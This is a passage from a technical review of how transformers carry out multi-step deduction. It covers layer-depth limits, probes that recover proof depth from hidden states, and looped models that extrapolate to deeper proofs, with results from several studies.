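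| Layers | Forward chaining | Combining one-condition rules |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4 | 16 |
| 8 | 6 | 64 |
| 12 | 10 | 1,024 |
| 24 | 22 | about 4 million |

The exact numbers depend on how many layers the model needs for reading and answering. When rules have several conditions, combination would usually stop much earlier than in the last column, because the model would run out of space.

In a theory without negation, a model that runs out of layers should make errors only on provable queries, because forward chaining that ends too soon misses some conclusions but never derives a false one. The model would answer False to every provable query beyond its limit and still be right about the unprovable ones. If provable and unprovable queries are equally common, accuracy would fall to 50%. A model that relies on statistical features would probably also answer True to some unprovable queries.

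A model could also stop well before it runs out of layers. A 12-layer model trained to depth 6 needs only about eight layers for forward chaining, so nothing in its training forces the other four to carry out further rounds. They might just pass the answer along. In Zhang and colleagues' construction, all the reasoning layers have the same weights, so every extra layer adds another round. An ordinary transformer has separate weights for each layer, and has to learn the same operation again in each one. (Looped models avoid this by reusing the same layers.)

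This earlier stop is a hypothesis, although the failure of Saparov and colleagues' model just beyond its training range supports it. RuleTaker's results are also consistent with it. RoBERTa-large, the 24-layer network it used, did well at depth 5 after training to depth 3, so a shortage of layers can't explain why it failed at depth 5 after training to depth 2. But the model trained to depth 2 may have learned statistical features instead of an incomplete version of forward chaining, and we can't tell which from its accuracy alone.

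Researchers could test the two explanations by training models with different numbers of layers on the same problems. If a lack of layers causes the failure, each extra layer should let the model solve proofs about one step deeper with forward chaining, or twice as deep with combination. If the later layers never learned to continue the deduction, adding layers should make little difference.

The results may not match either pattern exactly, since Brinkmann and colleagues' model used several methods at once. Vompa and Tammet suspect that their models also mix forward chaining with combination, partly because answers emerge in earlier layers when rules have only one condition. A model that mixes methods could lose accuracy gradually as proofs get deeper, rather than failing beyond a fixed depth.

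## Probes that recover the proof from inside the model

Brinkmann et al. and Saparov et al. altered the internal computations of small transformers and observed the effects to work out how the models find paths. This is much harder in a large language model, so many researchers fit probes instead. A probe for proof structure predicts which statements a proof needs and how deep in the proof each one is, even if the model writes only True or False.

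### Reading a proof tree from attention

In *Towards a Mechanistic Interpretation of Multi-Step Reasoning Capabilities of Language Models*, Hou, Li and colleagues (2023) built a probe that uses only attention weights. In LLaMA, a language model with 7 billion parameters, even a 100-token input produces millions of these weights. Hou and colleagues reduced them to one number per statement per layer, which measures how strongly the query draws on that statement. They also left out 13 of LLaMA's 32 layers, which could be removed with little effect on its accuracy. This leaves 19 numbers for each statement in a problem.

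The probe compares this list with the lists of statements it has labels for, and goes by the closest matches. Hou and colleagues calculated two scores:

- The *selection score* measures how well the probe separates the statements in the proof from the distractors.
- The *height score* measures how well it places the statements of the proof in the proof tree, where height 0 is the level of the starting facts.

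Both scores are relative to the same probe's performance on a network with random weights. If the probe gets 49 points out of 100 on the random network and 97 on the trained one, it has gained 48 of the 51 available points, for a score of about 94.

Hou and colleagues first tried this on GPT-2, an older and smaller model. They trained a separate copy to find the k-th smallest of 16 numbers for each k from 1 to 8. In the tree for this task, the k smallest numbers are at height 0 and the answer is above them. All eight copies were more than 91% accurate, with selection scores between 77 and 94 and height scores between 88 and 98. Before this training, GPT-2 could not do the task, and no score was above 26.

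The selection score was high in the first few layers, while the height score became high only at layer 10 of 12. GPT-2 therefore seems to narrow the list down to the k smallest numbers before picking one of them.

Hou and colleagues also checked whether GPT-2 depends on this attention. Each layer has several attention *heads*, some of which focus on numbers of a certain rank and others on certain positions in the list. Removing the 10% of heads most sensitive to rank reduced accuracy significantly, but removing the 40% most sensitive to position made little difference. They did not repeat this test on LLaMA.

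### LLaMA on one-step proofs

To test deduction, Hou and colleagues used ProofWriter questions with a single proof of depth 0 or 1. They tested one version of LLaMA prompted with four worked examples and another fine-tuned (trained further) on the task. The table gives the results at depth 1.

| Statements in the theory | Accuracy, prompted | Selection score, prompted | Selection score, fine-tuned | Height score, prompted | Height score, fine-tuned |
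|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 95.1 | 44.8 | 48.1 | 93.3 | 96.2 |
| 8 | 92.2 | 27.4 | 40.1 | 83.8 | 96.4 |
| 12 | 90.5 | 26.2 | 32.7 | 77.6 | 93.5 |
| 16 | 89.6 | 17.2 | 21.1 | 77.9 | 89.3 |
| 20 | 88.4 | 11.1 | 15.8 | 80.0 | 94.1 |
| 24 | 86.1 | 9.4 | 17.3 | 80.3 | 94.4 |

The fine-tuned model answered every question correctly, yet its selection score was only 17.3 with 24 statements. Unless it was using a shortcut, it must have distinguished the relevant statements from the others in a way the probe didn't detect. This may be partly because the probe averages over the heads, and a single head that picks out the right statements would hardly affect the average. A low probe score is therefore weak evidence that the information is absent.

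The probe's high scores on height may be easier to achieve than they look. A depth-1 proof consists of one rule and the facts it needs, so the statement at height 1 is presumably always the rule. The probe could therefore get the heights right even if LLaMA's attention only distinguishes sentences like "Big people are rough" from sentences like "Bob is big". Comparison with the random network only partly rules this out, because that network has not learned to respond to such differences in wording.

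In the prompted model, the selection score leveled off by layer 2, while the height score rose until the middle layers. Hou and colleagues conclude that LLaMA first finds the useful statements and then works out the reasoning step. We would expect this order from deduction, but because only one step could be observed, the result can't show whether later layers would repeat the process for a second or third step.

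### Probe scores and correct answers

To test whether the scores track accuracy, Hou and colleagues drew 2,048 random samples of 64 to 128 ProofWriter questions and calculated the prompted model's accuracy and probe scores on each. Accuracy had a correlation of 0.71 with the height score and 0.27 with the selection score. Theory size could explain part of these correlations, since accuracy and both scores tend to be lower for larger theories. It probably doesn't explain most of them, because the selection score falls more steeply with size but correlates less strongly with accuracy.

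Answers were also more stable where the height score was high. When Hou and colleagues negated one irrelevant statement in each problem, accuracy fell by around 10% where the score was below 0.7 (on a 0 to 1 scale) and rose by around 4% where it was high.

The selection score can be high even when the model does badly. LLaMA's was above 96 on a set of school science questions, but the model answered only about 56% of them correctly. When Hou and colleagues lengthened GPT-2's lists to 64 numbers and raised k to 32, its accuracy fell from nearly 100% to about 15%. The height score dropped to zero at around k = 20, while the selection score stayed above 30. GPT-2 was still finding some of the relevant numbers but could no longer pick the right one among them.

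A deduction model might fail in the same way beyond its training depth, by attending to the right rules without carrying out all the steps. The GPT-2 result doesn't test this, because each copy was tested on the value of k it had trained on.

### Scoring statements by their depth

Zhong, He and colleagues (2026) studied longer proofs in *LLMs Think with DAGs*. They turned each ProofWriter proof into a directed acyclic graph (DAG), a set of points joined by arrows that never form a loop. An arrow runs from each condition of a rule to the conclusion. Unlike a tree, a DAG allows one conclusion to support several later ones.

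Unlike the rest of this literature, they measure depth by counting the steps on the longest path from each statement to the query, then reversing the scale so that the query has the greatest depth. In the four-rule theory from the first section, with query F, this gives A depth 0, B depth 1, C depth 2, E depth 3 and F depth 4. The fact D also gets depth 2 because it is two steps from F, although its proof depth is 0.

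The model receives the theory followed by a single statement from the proof, such as E. Zhong and colleagues average the hidden states of that statement's tokens at one layer and multiply the result by a list of learned weights, which gives a single number, the statement's score. They fit the weights on pairs of statements from the same proof whose depths differ by one. If the deeper statement's score is higher by Δ, the penalty for that pair is

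log(1 + e^(−Δ)).

The penalty is 0.13 when the deeper statement scores 2 points higher than the other, 0.69 when the scores are equal, and 2.13 when the deeper statement scores 2 points lower. The penalty depends only on the difference between the scores, so the probe learns an order rather than fixed values.

Zhong and colleagues' main results are for Qwen3-14B, which has 40 layers. The probe's ordering improved rapidly in the early layers, was best around layer 25, and became slightly worse toward the end. Two other probes, which predict the distance between two statements and whether an arrow joins them, were also best around layer 25. The researchers found a similar pattern in smaller Qwen3 models, in four models from other families, and on arithmetic word problems.

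The best layer also depended on the statement's depth. Shallow statements were easiest to place from earlier layers, and deeper ones from later layers. This is what we would expect if the model derives conclusions over successive layers, as in forward chaining. However, the input includes the statement, so the model only has to check a conclusion, not generate one.

### Controls on the depth score

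Zhong and colleagues compared their probe with three controls. One used the statement without the theory, another replaced the hidden states with simple word features, and the last kept the hidden states but shuffled the depth labels. The real probe did much better than all three. These controls are necessary because a probe can succeed for irrelevant reasons. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026), for example, a probe distinguished three types of reasoning perfectly, but only because the tasks had different formats.

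The controls leave in place at least one simple cue, which is that given facts appear word for word in the theory and derived conclusions usually don't. Even if the model encodes only whether a sentence appeared in the theory, the probe could use that to place many facts below conclusions. The statement-only control can't detect this because removing the theory also removes the cue. Testing the probe only on derived conclusions would show whether it depends on the cue.

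Depth is also difficult to probe because it depends on the query, which is not in the probe's input. If the theory also contained D → X and the query were X, the fact D would have depth 0 instead of 2, but the probe's input would be the same, so no probe could get both cases right.

Zhong and colleagues also used the three probes together to reconstruct the proof graph at different points as Qwen3-14B wrote out its reasoning. At the start, the reconstructions were about equally good whether or not the final answer would be correct. They then improved steadily when the answer was correct and stayed roughly the same when it was wrong.

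To test whether the probed structure affects the answer, the researchers nudged the hidden states of a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, toward values from which the probes would predict the correct graph. They took 121 problems the model had originally got wrong and ran each three times. Without a nudge, 47 of the 363 runs gave the right answer, and with nudges at three points in the text, 73 did. On problems the model had originally got right, accuracy hardly changed. This is evidence that the model uses something related to the probed structure. The published results compare nudging only with not nudging, so they don't show how much a random nudge of the same size would have helped.

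### Probes applied to deeper problems

Zhong and colleagues fitted and tested their depth probe on the same range of depths, and their models had trained on huge amounts of text with no known limit on proof depth. We therefore can't tell from these results what happens to the depth score beyond a model's training depth. Two other studies each address part of this question.

In *H-Probes*, Dawes, Sharma and colleagues (2026) showed language models a text drawing of a small binary tree and asked for the shortest path between certain nodes. One probe predicted a node's depth below the root from the model's hidden state at that node in the written path, and another predicted the distance between two nodes. They fitted both probes on trees of depth 1 and 2, then applied them to trees of depth 3 and 4.

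In a 14-billion-parameter model, the distance probe worked well on the deeper trees, but the depth probe's predictions correlated only weakly with the true depths, at about 0.2 to 0.3. Dawes and colleagues suggest that distance can be worked out from nearby nodes, while depth requires a stable reference to the root. However, the depth probe was already weak on shallow trees, with a correlation of 0.37 at its best layer, so the deeper trees may not have weakened it much. The correlation also includes the shallow nodes of deep trees, so we can't tell from it whether the probe scored nodes at depths 3 and 4 higher than those at depth 2.

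The task is also fairly different from rule-based deduction. The drawing presumably shows each node's level, so the model doesn't have to derive it, and the model could write out its reasoning before giving the path. Its training wasn't limited to shallow trees either.

*Physics of Language Models* (2024) describes a 12-layer transformer trained from scratch on arithmetic word problems with solutions of up to 15 operations, then tested on problems with 20 to 23. The researchers used probes to predict, for example, whether the model had enough information to calculate a quantity in the next step. The probes remained accurate on the longer problems, except on the hardest ones, where the model's own accuracy fell to about 80%. However, the model wrote out every step, and the probes did not measure depth.

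Probes may work less well on longer problems. *Real-Time Progress Prediction in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) reports a probe that estimates how far a model has got in its written reasoning. The probe was 35.9% accurate on familiar kinds of problems and 21.2% accurate on unfamiliar ones, and the signal was weaker in longer texts.

### A test at unseen depth

A limited literature search found no study of rule-based proofs that fitted a depth probe on shallow statements and applied it to deeper ones in a model trained only on shallow questions. Vompa and Tammet probed for provability, but report those results within the training depth. A suitable experiment could work as follows:

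1. Train a transformer to give direct answers to questions up to depth 3, using theories with no deeper conclusions.
2. Generate new theories that reach depth 5. Give the model each theory with one provable statement at a time, and record the hidden states at every layer.
3. Fit a probe on the statements at depths 0 to 3, using the ordinary definition of proof depth.
4. Apply the probe, without refitting it, to statements at depths 4 and 5 in other theories.

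The probe must be able to output a number higher than any it produced during fitting. A ranking probe like Zhong and colleagues' can do this, and so can a linear regression that predicts depth directly. A classifier fitted on depths 0 to 3 has no output for depth 4, so it would assign every deeper statement to one of the old depths, even if the hidden states distinguished them perfectly. In Zhong and colleagues' experiments, regression and ranking gave similar results, while a classifier was worse at identifying the final conclusion.

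The table shows invented average scores for three possible outcomes. Bold marks the unseen depths.

| Outcome | Depth 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | **4** | **5** |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The score keeps rising | 0.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 3.9 | 4.7 |
| It stays at the trained maximum | 0.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.1 |
| It loses order | 0.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 1.4 | 2.2 |

If the score keeps rising beyond the training depth, the hidden states still distinguish deeper conclusions from shallower ones as they did within it. A deduction procedure that continues past the rounds it needed in training could explain this, but so could a statistical feature that increases with depth. If the model still gave wrong answers at depths 4 and 5, the problem would more likely be in how it turns this information into an answer.

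If the score stays at the trained maximum, the model may have learned a category such as "deep" without distinguishing further levels. Or it may stop deducing after three rounds, in which case statements at depths 4 and 5 should score about the same as statements with no proof. Researchers could tell these explanations apart by also scoring some unprovable statements.

A loss of order could mean that the model no longer computes anything related to depth, or that it represents greater depths differently. Fitting a second probe on all six depths would help distinguish these cases. If the second probe orders depths 4 and 5 correctly on new theories, the model contains the information, but the first probe's weights don't extract it.

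A rank correlation over all depths can hide a probe's failure at the deepest ones. With one statement at each depth from 0 to 5, a probe that orders the first three correctly but gives the last three the same score has a correlation of 0.94. If it puts the last three in reverse order, the correlation is still 0.77. A better measure is how often the probe scores a depth-4 statement above a depth-3 one, and a depth-5 statement above a depth-4 one, where guessing would be right half the time.

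These comparisons should use statements from the same theory, so that text length can't reveal the depth. *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* (2026) uses this design to study models' answers rather than their hidden states. Its queries cover six depths, from 0 to 10, for each of 50 theories. Both longer theories and deeper queries made errors more likely.

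Researchers should also choose the layer using only depths 0 to 3, since picking the one that works best at depth 5 would make the result look better than it is. They should report results for every layer, because if deeper conclusions emerge in later layers, as Zhong and colleagues' results suggest, a probe at layer 20 might recover the order at depth 5 even when one at layer 15 fails to.

The version of RuleTaker trained to depth 3 did well at depth 5, but the version trained to depth 2 did not. Researchers could compare the two by fitting a probe on depths 0 to 2 in each and checking whether the score keeps rising only in the version trained to depth 3.

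## Repeating the same layers for deeper proofs

The later layers of an ordinary transformer may not learn to perform a deduction step if the training proofs are too shallow to require it. A *looped model* applies the same block of layers repeatedly, so the block that performs step 3 also performs step 7. If training to depth 3 produces a block that reliably carries out one step, running it four more times might be enough for depth 7.

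### One block, many passes

A looped model turns the input into vectors, runs them through a block of one or more layers, and feeds the resulting hidden states back into the same block. If h_r stands for all the hidden states after pass r, and f for the block, then

h_(r+1) = f(h_r).

After the last pass, the model reads its answer from the hidden states. A block that performs one round of forward chaining per pass would reach F on the fourth pass in the four-rule theory from the first section. Unlike ProofWriter's iterative method, a looped model keeps its intermediate results in the hidden states and still gives a direct answer.

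Eight passes through a four-layer block take about as much computation as 32 ordinary layers but use about an eighth of the weights. Some designs add the original input again on every pass so that it stays available. Others give the block the number of the current pass, or use a gate that mixes the new hidden states with the old ones.

During training, researchers can fix the number of passes, draw it at random, or match it to the number of steps in each problem. At test time, they can raise it without retraining the model. They can also let the model stop by itself. In *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026) stop the model when its prediction barely changes from one pass to the next and its confidence is fairly high. When they checked only for change, the model often stopped too early, because its prediction can stay almost the same while its confidence is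 still low.

### Chains of memorized facts

Kohli and colleagues trained models on 2,000 facts that link 200 entities by 10 relations. A question gives a starting entity and a list of relations, like "Who is the boss of the neighbor of Ann's teacher?", and the model has to name the final entity. The question doesn't include the facts, so the model must memorize them in its weights. Following each relation is one *hop*, which resembles applying a rule with one condition.

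Training began with single facts and two-hop questions. Whenever a model reached 95% on new questions at its current hop limit, Kohli and colleagues added questions with one more hop, so each model ended up with its own training depth. The looped models repeated a four-layer block.

A model trained with six passes through the same layers learned questions of up to 13 hops, and one trained with eight passes learned up to 16. Even with shared weights, all the models struggled beyond those depths when they ran only as many passes as in training. With more passes, the six-pass model reached 17 hops and the eight-pass model reached 24. Extra passes didn't help models trained with four or fewer.

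The eight-pass model had trained on deeper questions, so Kohli and colleagues also compared models that had all trained on questions of up to 12 hops. The model trained with six passes reached 14 hops, and the one trained with eight reached 19. A model trained with a randomly varying number of passes, between two and eight, also reached 19.

Ordinary transformers with 8, 16 and 24 layers often learned to answer deeper questions than a four-layer one, which managed only two or three hops. None of them extrapolated beyond its training depth, and looped models using the same amount of computation learned to answer deeper questions than they did.

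One reason applies only to memorized facts. An ordinary transformer may store a fact only in its early layers, where a later hop can't use it. Kohli and colleagues found signs of this in two-hop questions that combined facts the model had learned only separately. An ordinary eight-layer model identified the intermediate entity only around layer 7, too late to look up the second fact. A looped model can look up any fact on every pass. When the rules are in the input, as in RuleTaker, every layer can use them, so ordinary transformers don't have this problem.

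The pace of learning also suggests that the looped models acquired a reusable step. The model with a varying number of passes needed more than 1.3 million training updates to learn questions of up to four hops, but very few more to learn questions of up to 19. However, the results depended on the starting weights. The successful models started with a block that left its input unchanged. When Kohli and colleagues used standard starting weights, five runs of the same model behaved very differently from one another, and some gained nothing from extra passes.

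Models did much better on an earlier version of the dataset, where those trained on up to 40 hops did well at 80, but they were using a shortcut. Several entities could lead to the same one. Many people can have the same employer, for example, so a hop to "employer" discards information about where the chain began. After enough hops, the last few relations almost determined the answer. Kohli and colleagues discovered this when they replaced hidden states in a 60-hop question and found that only changes near the end of the list had much effect. They then removed the shortcut by rebuilding the data so that each relation links every entity to a different one.

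### Graphs, expressions and family relations in the input

Chen (2026), in *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer*, tested looped models on three tasks that state each problem in the input. In the first, the model judges whether a path leads from one point in a graph to another. The graph's links limit the model's attention so each point can draw only on points linked to it, which means information can travel at most one link per pass.

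Chen trained the model on paths of one to five hops, with five to eight passes, and tested it with up to 20 passes. The table shows its accuracy at unseen depths when it had enough passes. Guessing would give 50% accuracy.

| Hops | Ordinary transformer | Looped model |
|---|---|---|
| **6** | 77 | 100 |
| **8** | about 50 | 100 |
| **10** | about 50 | about 50 |
| **12** | about 50 | about 50 |

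The looped model's accuracy was perfect up to 1.6 times its training depth and then collapsed. Up to eight hops, the model needed as many passes as hops, and with one pass fewer its accuracy fell to chance. A shortage of passes doesn't explain the collapse at 10 hops, since 20 were available. A version with vectors twice as wide scored 84% at 10 hops, but no version Chen tried solved 12.

The comparison with the ordinary transformer may be less informative than it looks. Judging by its parameter count, that model had only five or six layers. If its attention was restricted in the same way, it could not have solved eight-hop problems whatever it had learned. In that case, the result would show that running more steps at test time helps, but not that a deep enough ordinary transformer would have failed.

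The second task is to evaluate nested Boolean expressions similar to those He used. After training to nesting depth 8, the looped model was still more than 90% accurate at depth 14. An ordinary transformer with about six times as many parameters averaged 97% at unseen depths, compared with 95% for the looped model, so extrapolation on this task doesn't depend on repeating layers. Chen suggests that extrapolation is more gradual here than on graphs because attention can reach across several levels of nesting at once.

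The third task uses shuffled sentences about family relations, with irrelevant ones mixed in. The model trained on chains of two to five relations. Its accuracy was at least 66% at six and seven relations, given enough passes, but close to chance by nine. Of the three tasks, this one has the text most like RuleTaker's and produced the weakest result.

Chen also tried grading the model's answer after every pass during training, instead of only after the last. This made extrapolation worse. After one pass on a 12-hop graph, information cannot have traveled from the start to the goal, so a model that relied only on following links would do no better than chance. The models trained this way scored 65 to 69%, presumably by using statistical features such as the number of links in the graph. They no longer solved 10-hop problems, even with the wider vectors and many passes.

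Learned stopping also worked poorly on deeper problems. Chen trained a looped model to decide separately for each token when to stop, with a penalty for using more passes. On graphs of 8 to 12 hops, it updated the start and goal only about 4.5 times on average and was 50% accurate. It had learned how long to run on shallow problems and didn't increase the number of passes enough for deeper ones.

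### What changes from pass to pass

Sesodia, Sock and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Loop*, used probes to check whether a looped model advances through a problem step by step, which accuracy alone doesn't show. The model is given 16 links in random order that form a single cycle, and it must find the point a given number of hops from the start. They trained and tested on the same range of 1 to 15 hops, so the study doesn't measure extrapolation.

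On four-hop questions, the probes found the intermediate points one after another in a looped model with a four-layer block and eight passes, and the answer appeared by the end of the fourth pass. In an ordinary 32-layer model that also solved the task, the probes found nothing beyond the starting point in the first 25 layers, then all three intermediate points and the answer between layers 26 and 30. Sesodia and colleagues confirmed that the looped model uses its intermediate results by replacing hidden states with ones from a question with a different starting point.

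But the looped models spread the hops over however many passes they had in training, so one pass did not always correspond to one hop. A proof four steps deeper may therefore not need exactly four more passes.

*Learning to Compute Is Not Learning to Retain or Reuse* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence of step-by-step computation. Each input describes a small machine with four to eight states and a table of transitions, such as "in state A, on reading 0, go to state B and output 1", followed by a list of up to 32 symbols. The model has to give the machine's state and output after the last symbol. In training, the model made one pass through the repeated layers per symbol.

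The model worked out the result for symbol k on pass k. To test whether later steps depend on that result, Zhou and colleagues ran the same machine on two lists that differed only in the first eight symbols. They copied a single hidden state, at symbol 8 after pass 8, from one run into the other. In each of ten models, they made 237 such swaps where the correct continuations differed. Every time, all the results from symbol 9 to 32 matched the run that the hidden state came from. This is close to direct proof that the model executes the machine one step at a time, at least up to the length it trained on.

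### Too many passes

The same models became less accurate when they kept running after reaching the right answers. On lists of 32 symbols, they were 100% correct after 32 passes, 60.8% after 33 and 22.3% after 64. The extra passes overwrote correct answers because nothing in training required the models to keep them.

Small changes in training largely fixed this. In one version, Zhou and colleagues graded the result at one randomly chosen symbol in each list instead of always at the last. The model then had to keep an early symbol's result until the final pass, and accuracy after 64 passes rose to 99.8%. In another version, they varied the number of passes in training, and accuracy after 64 passes was 97.9%. These models also did well on lists of 64 symbols, twice the training length. After 96 passes, the first version scored 82.7% and the second 93.0%.

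A model may still need to update a symbol's hidden state after the correct answer first appears there. When Zhou and colleagues froze each symbol's hidden state on the pass where its answer first appeared, final accuracy fell to 4.1% in the first version and 6.3% in the second. Freezing it four passes later did not reduce accuracy. A rule that stops updating each token as soon as its answer looks right could therefore cause later steps to fail.

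Kohli and colleagues found a similar decline on memorized facts. They measured how far the correct entity's score exceeded that of its strongest competitor. This margin grew with each pass up to a peak, then shrank. The peak was lower for questions with more hops, so a smaller drop was enough to produce a wrong answer. The margin shrank more slowly in the model trained with a varying number of passes.

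Ideally, the hidden states would settle at a *fixed point*, where another pass through the layers changes nothing. Forward chaining reaches a fixed point once it has derived every fact it can. *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part II* (2026) reports that hidden states in Huginn, a looped language model, tend toward fixed points, though the number of passes needed varies by token.

Settling to a fixed point is only useful if that point depends on the problem. Labovich (2026), in *Stability and Generalization in Looped Transformers*, proved that looped networks that receive the input only once can't have fixed points that depend strongly on it. Adding the input again on every pass, together with suitable normalization, can make the fixed points stable and specific to the problem. His experiments on chess, sudoku and sums agreed with this analysis. But Kohli and colleagues found that adding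 the input again did not stop the decline on their task.

Other models never settle on an answer. *Scaling to Tens of Thousands of Test-Time Iterations with Loop-Native Attention Residuals* (2026) describes a looped model that solved 62.2% of a set of hard sudoku puzzles after the equivalent of 468 layers, its best result, but only 58.1% after 1,872. In the second half of its run, it changed a cell's value an average of 77 times per puzzle and ended with slightly more errors. A variant that could use the results of earlier passes kept improving over the same range and reached 90.9%.

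Extra passes don't always reduce accuracy. On Chen's Boolean expressions, accuracy held steady up to 24 passes, although training used at most 16. Chen attributes this to the gate, which initially keeps about 88% of the old hidden state on each pass.

### Why the same update first helps and then hurts

In *Learning to Extrapolate in Depth with Looped Transformers*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) worked out mathematically how extra passes can first extend a model's range and then cause errors. Their model judges which points in a graph are connected. As in the study by Ye and colleagues, the input includes the links, which work in both directions.

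The input is a matrix P that describes how a signal spreads from each point to its neighbors in one step. Each pass triples the number of steps, so t passes cover 3^t. The state of the model after t passes is

H_t = E + q_t (P^(3^t) − E).

Here E is a matrix whose entries are all 1/N, where N is the number of points. It treats every pair of points alike, so it contains no information about the graph. The number q_t sets how much of the graph's structure remains. The model only spreads the signal further if q_t is 1, while every pair of points looks equally connected if q_t is close to 0.

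Training pushes q_t below 1. After K training passes, the signal may not yet have spread evenly through each connected part of the graph, and this leaves an average error δ. Reducing q_K shrinks that error but also blurs the boundaries between the parts. The total error is proportional to

q_K² δ + (1 − q_K)² κ,

where κ is the average number of separate parts minus one. The minimum is at q_K = κ/(κ + δ). If δ is a ninth of κ, for example, the best value is 0.9.

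That compromise is harmless at the training depth, but its effect compounds when the block runs past that depth. Suppose K = 3 and q₃ = 0.9. The table tracks a test graph with two separate parts of equal size, assuming the signal has already spread evenly within each. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, two points count as connected when the model's score for them exceeds 0.5.

| Passes | Steps covered | q_t | Score for two points in different parts |
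|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 27 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 81 | 0.72 | 0.16 |
| 5 | 243 | 0.38 | 0.45 |
| 6 | 729 | 0.05 | 0.90 |

At six passes, the model predicts connections that don't exist. This block would fail on a graph that needs more than 243 steps, because the false connections appear before the signal has spread far enough. For easier graphs, a range of passes gives the right answer for every pair. In one of Yang and colleagues' experiments, a block trained with three passes on chains of four points solved chains of 16 points with six passes, but failed with fewer or more.

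Training with more passes leaves a smaller error δ, which brings q_t closer to 1 and widens the useful range. More passes can also make the block harder to train. From the same starting weights, blocks trained with up to four passes reached the best solution, while those trained with six or eight barely improved.

The theory covers a very simplified transformer that has no softmax (the function that normally turns attention scores into weights) and no separate transformation of each vector. It also assumes unlimited training data and specially chosen starting weights. It doesn't explain the decline in Zhou and colleagues' models, which lost answers because training never required them to keep any. But it predicts that too few passes will make a model miss connections and that too many will make it report connections that don't exist. In a deduction task, the corresponding errors would be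 answering False to provable queries and True to unprovable ones.

### Rules with several conditions

Most of these tasks are simpler than deduction in one important way. The next table shows where the facts and rules are in each study, and what the model must have worked out before each step.

| Study | Facts and rules | Needed for one step |
|---|---|---|
| Kohli and colleagues | Memorized in the weights | One entity |
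| Chen, graphs | In the input | One reachable point |
| Chen, Boolean expressions | Expression in the input, meaning of "and" and "or" in the weights | One or two values |
| Chen, family relations | Relations in the input, how to combine them in the weights | The relation so far |
| Sesodia and colleagues | In the input | One point |
| Zhou and colleagues | In the input | One state (the symbol is given) |
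| Yang and colleagues | In the input | One connection |
| Vompa and Tammet | In the input | One to three conditions |

To apply C and D → E, a model has to establish both C and D, possibly in different rounds, and keep the first until it has the second. A model that follows links could wrongly derive E from C alone. The tripling in Yang and colleagues' model also relies on joining paths end to end, which takes a lot of computation when rules have several conditions. Boolean expressions do combine two values, but, as in He's experiments, the model doesn't have to find the right rule.

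Repeating a block is still a natural way to perform forward chaining. Zhang and colleagues' hand-built network for SimpleLogic is essentially a looped model, since its reasoning layers share weights. Its threshold in each round also restores clear truth values, which should prevent the gradual blurring in Yang and colleagues' model. Because the network was built by hand, it doesn't show whether training would find such a block.

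Vompa and Tammet trained a looped model on real rule-based problems. They replaced their standard model's eight layers with a single layer applied eight times, and kept the paired problems and written derivations in training. The table shows direct answers for theories with up to 30 predicates, averaged over three runs, with unseen depths in bold.

| Test sampler | Depth | Eight separate layers | One layer, eight passes |
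|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-priority | 0–6 | 99.2 | 99.9 |
| Rule-priority | **7–12** | 73.4 | 76.5 |
| Label-priority | 0–6 | 89.1 | 95.9 |
| Label-priority | **7–12** | 63.4 | 63.4 |
| Modified label-priority | 0–6 | 97.8 | 99.4 |
| Modified label-priority | **7–12** | 78.8 | 79.4 |

At trained depths, sharing the layer raised accuracy on label-priority problems by almost seven points, although the model had trained only on rule-priority ones. This suggests that the shared layer learned something less dependent on the sampler. When the layer lacked the stage that transforms each vector separately after attention, sharing made little difference to accuracy.

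Sharing layers made no clear difference at unseen depths. Accuracy rose three points on rule-priority problems, which is within the variation between runs, and fell six points on the modified label-priority sampler with larger theories of up to 60 predicates. But the looped model made only eight passes. If each pass performs one round of forward chaining, that is too few to reach depths 9 to 12, so the experiment doesn't test the main advantage of a looped model.

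On depth-6 problems from the label-priority sampler, the model settled on its answer only after at least six passes, as forward chaining would require. It settled earlier on rule-priority problems of the same depth, which suggests that it combined rules or used statistical features. It may therefore have used a faster method where one worked and something closer to forward chaining elsewhere.

The missing experiment is to train such a model on proofs up to depth 6 with a varying number of passes, then test it at depth 12 with 8 to 30 passes. If the model performs forward chaining, it should need about one more pass for each extra round, on problems from both samplers and for rules with one, two or three conditions. If it combines rules, it should need far fewer passes when rules have one condition, but only slightly fewer when they have two or three.
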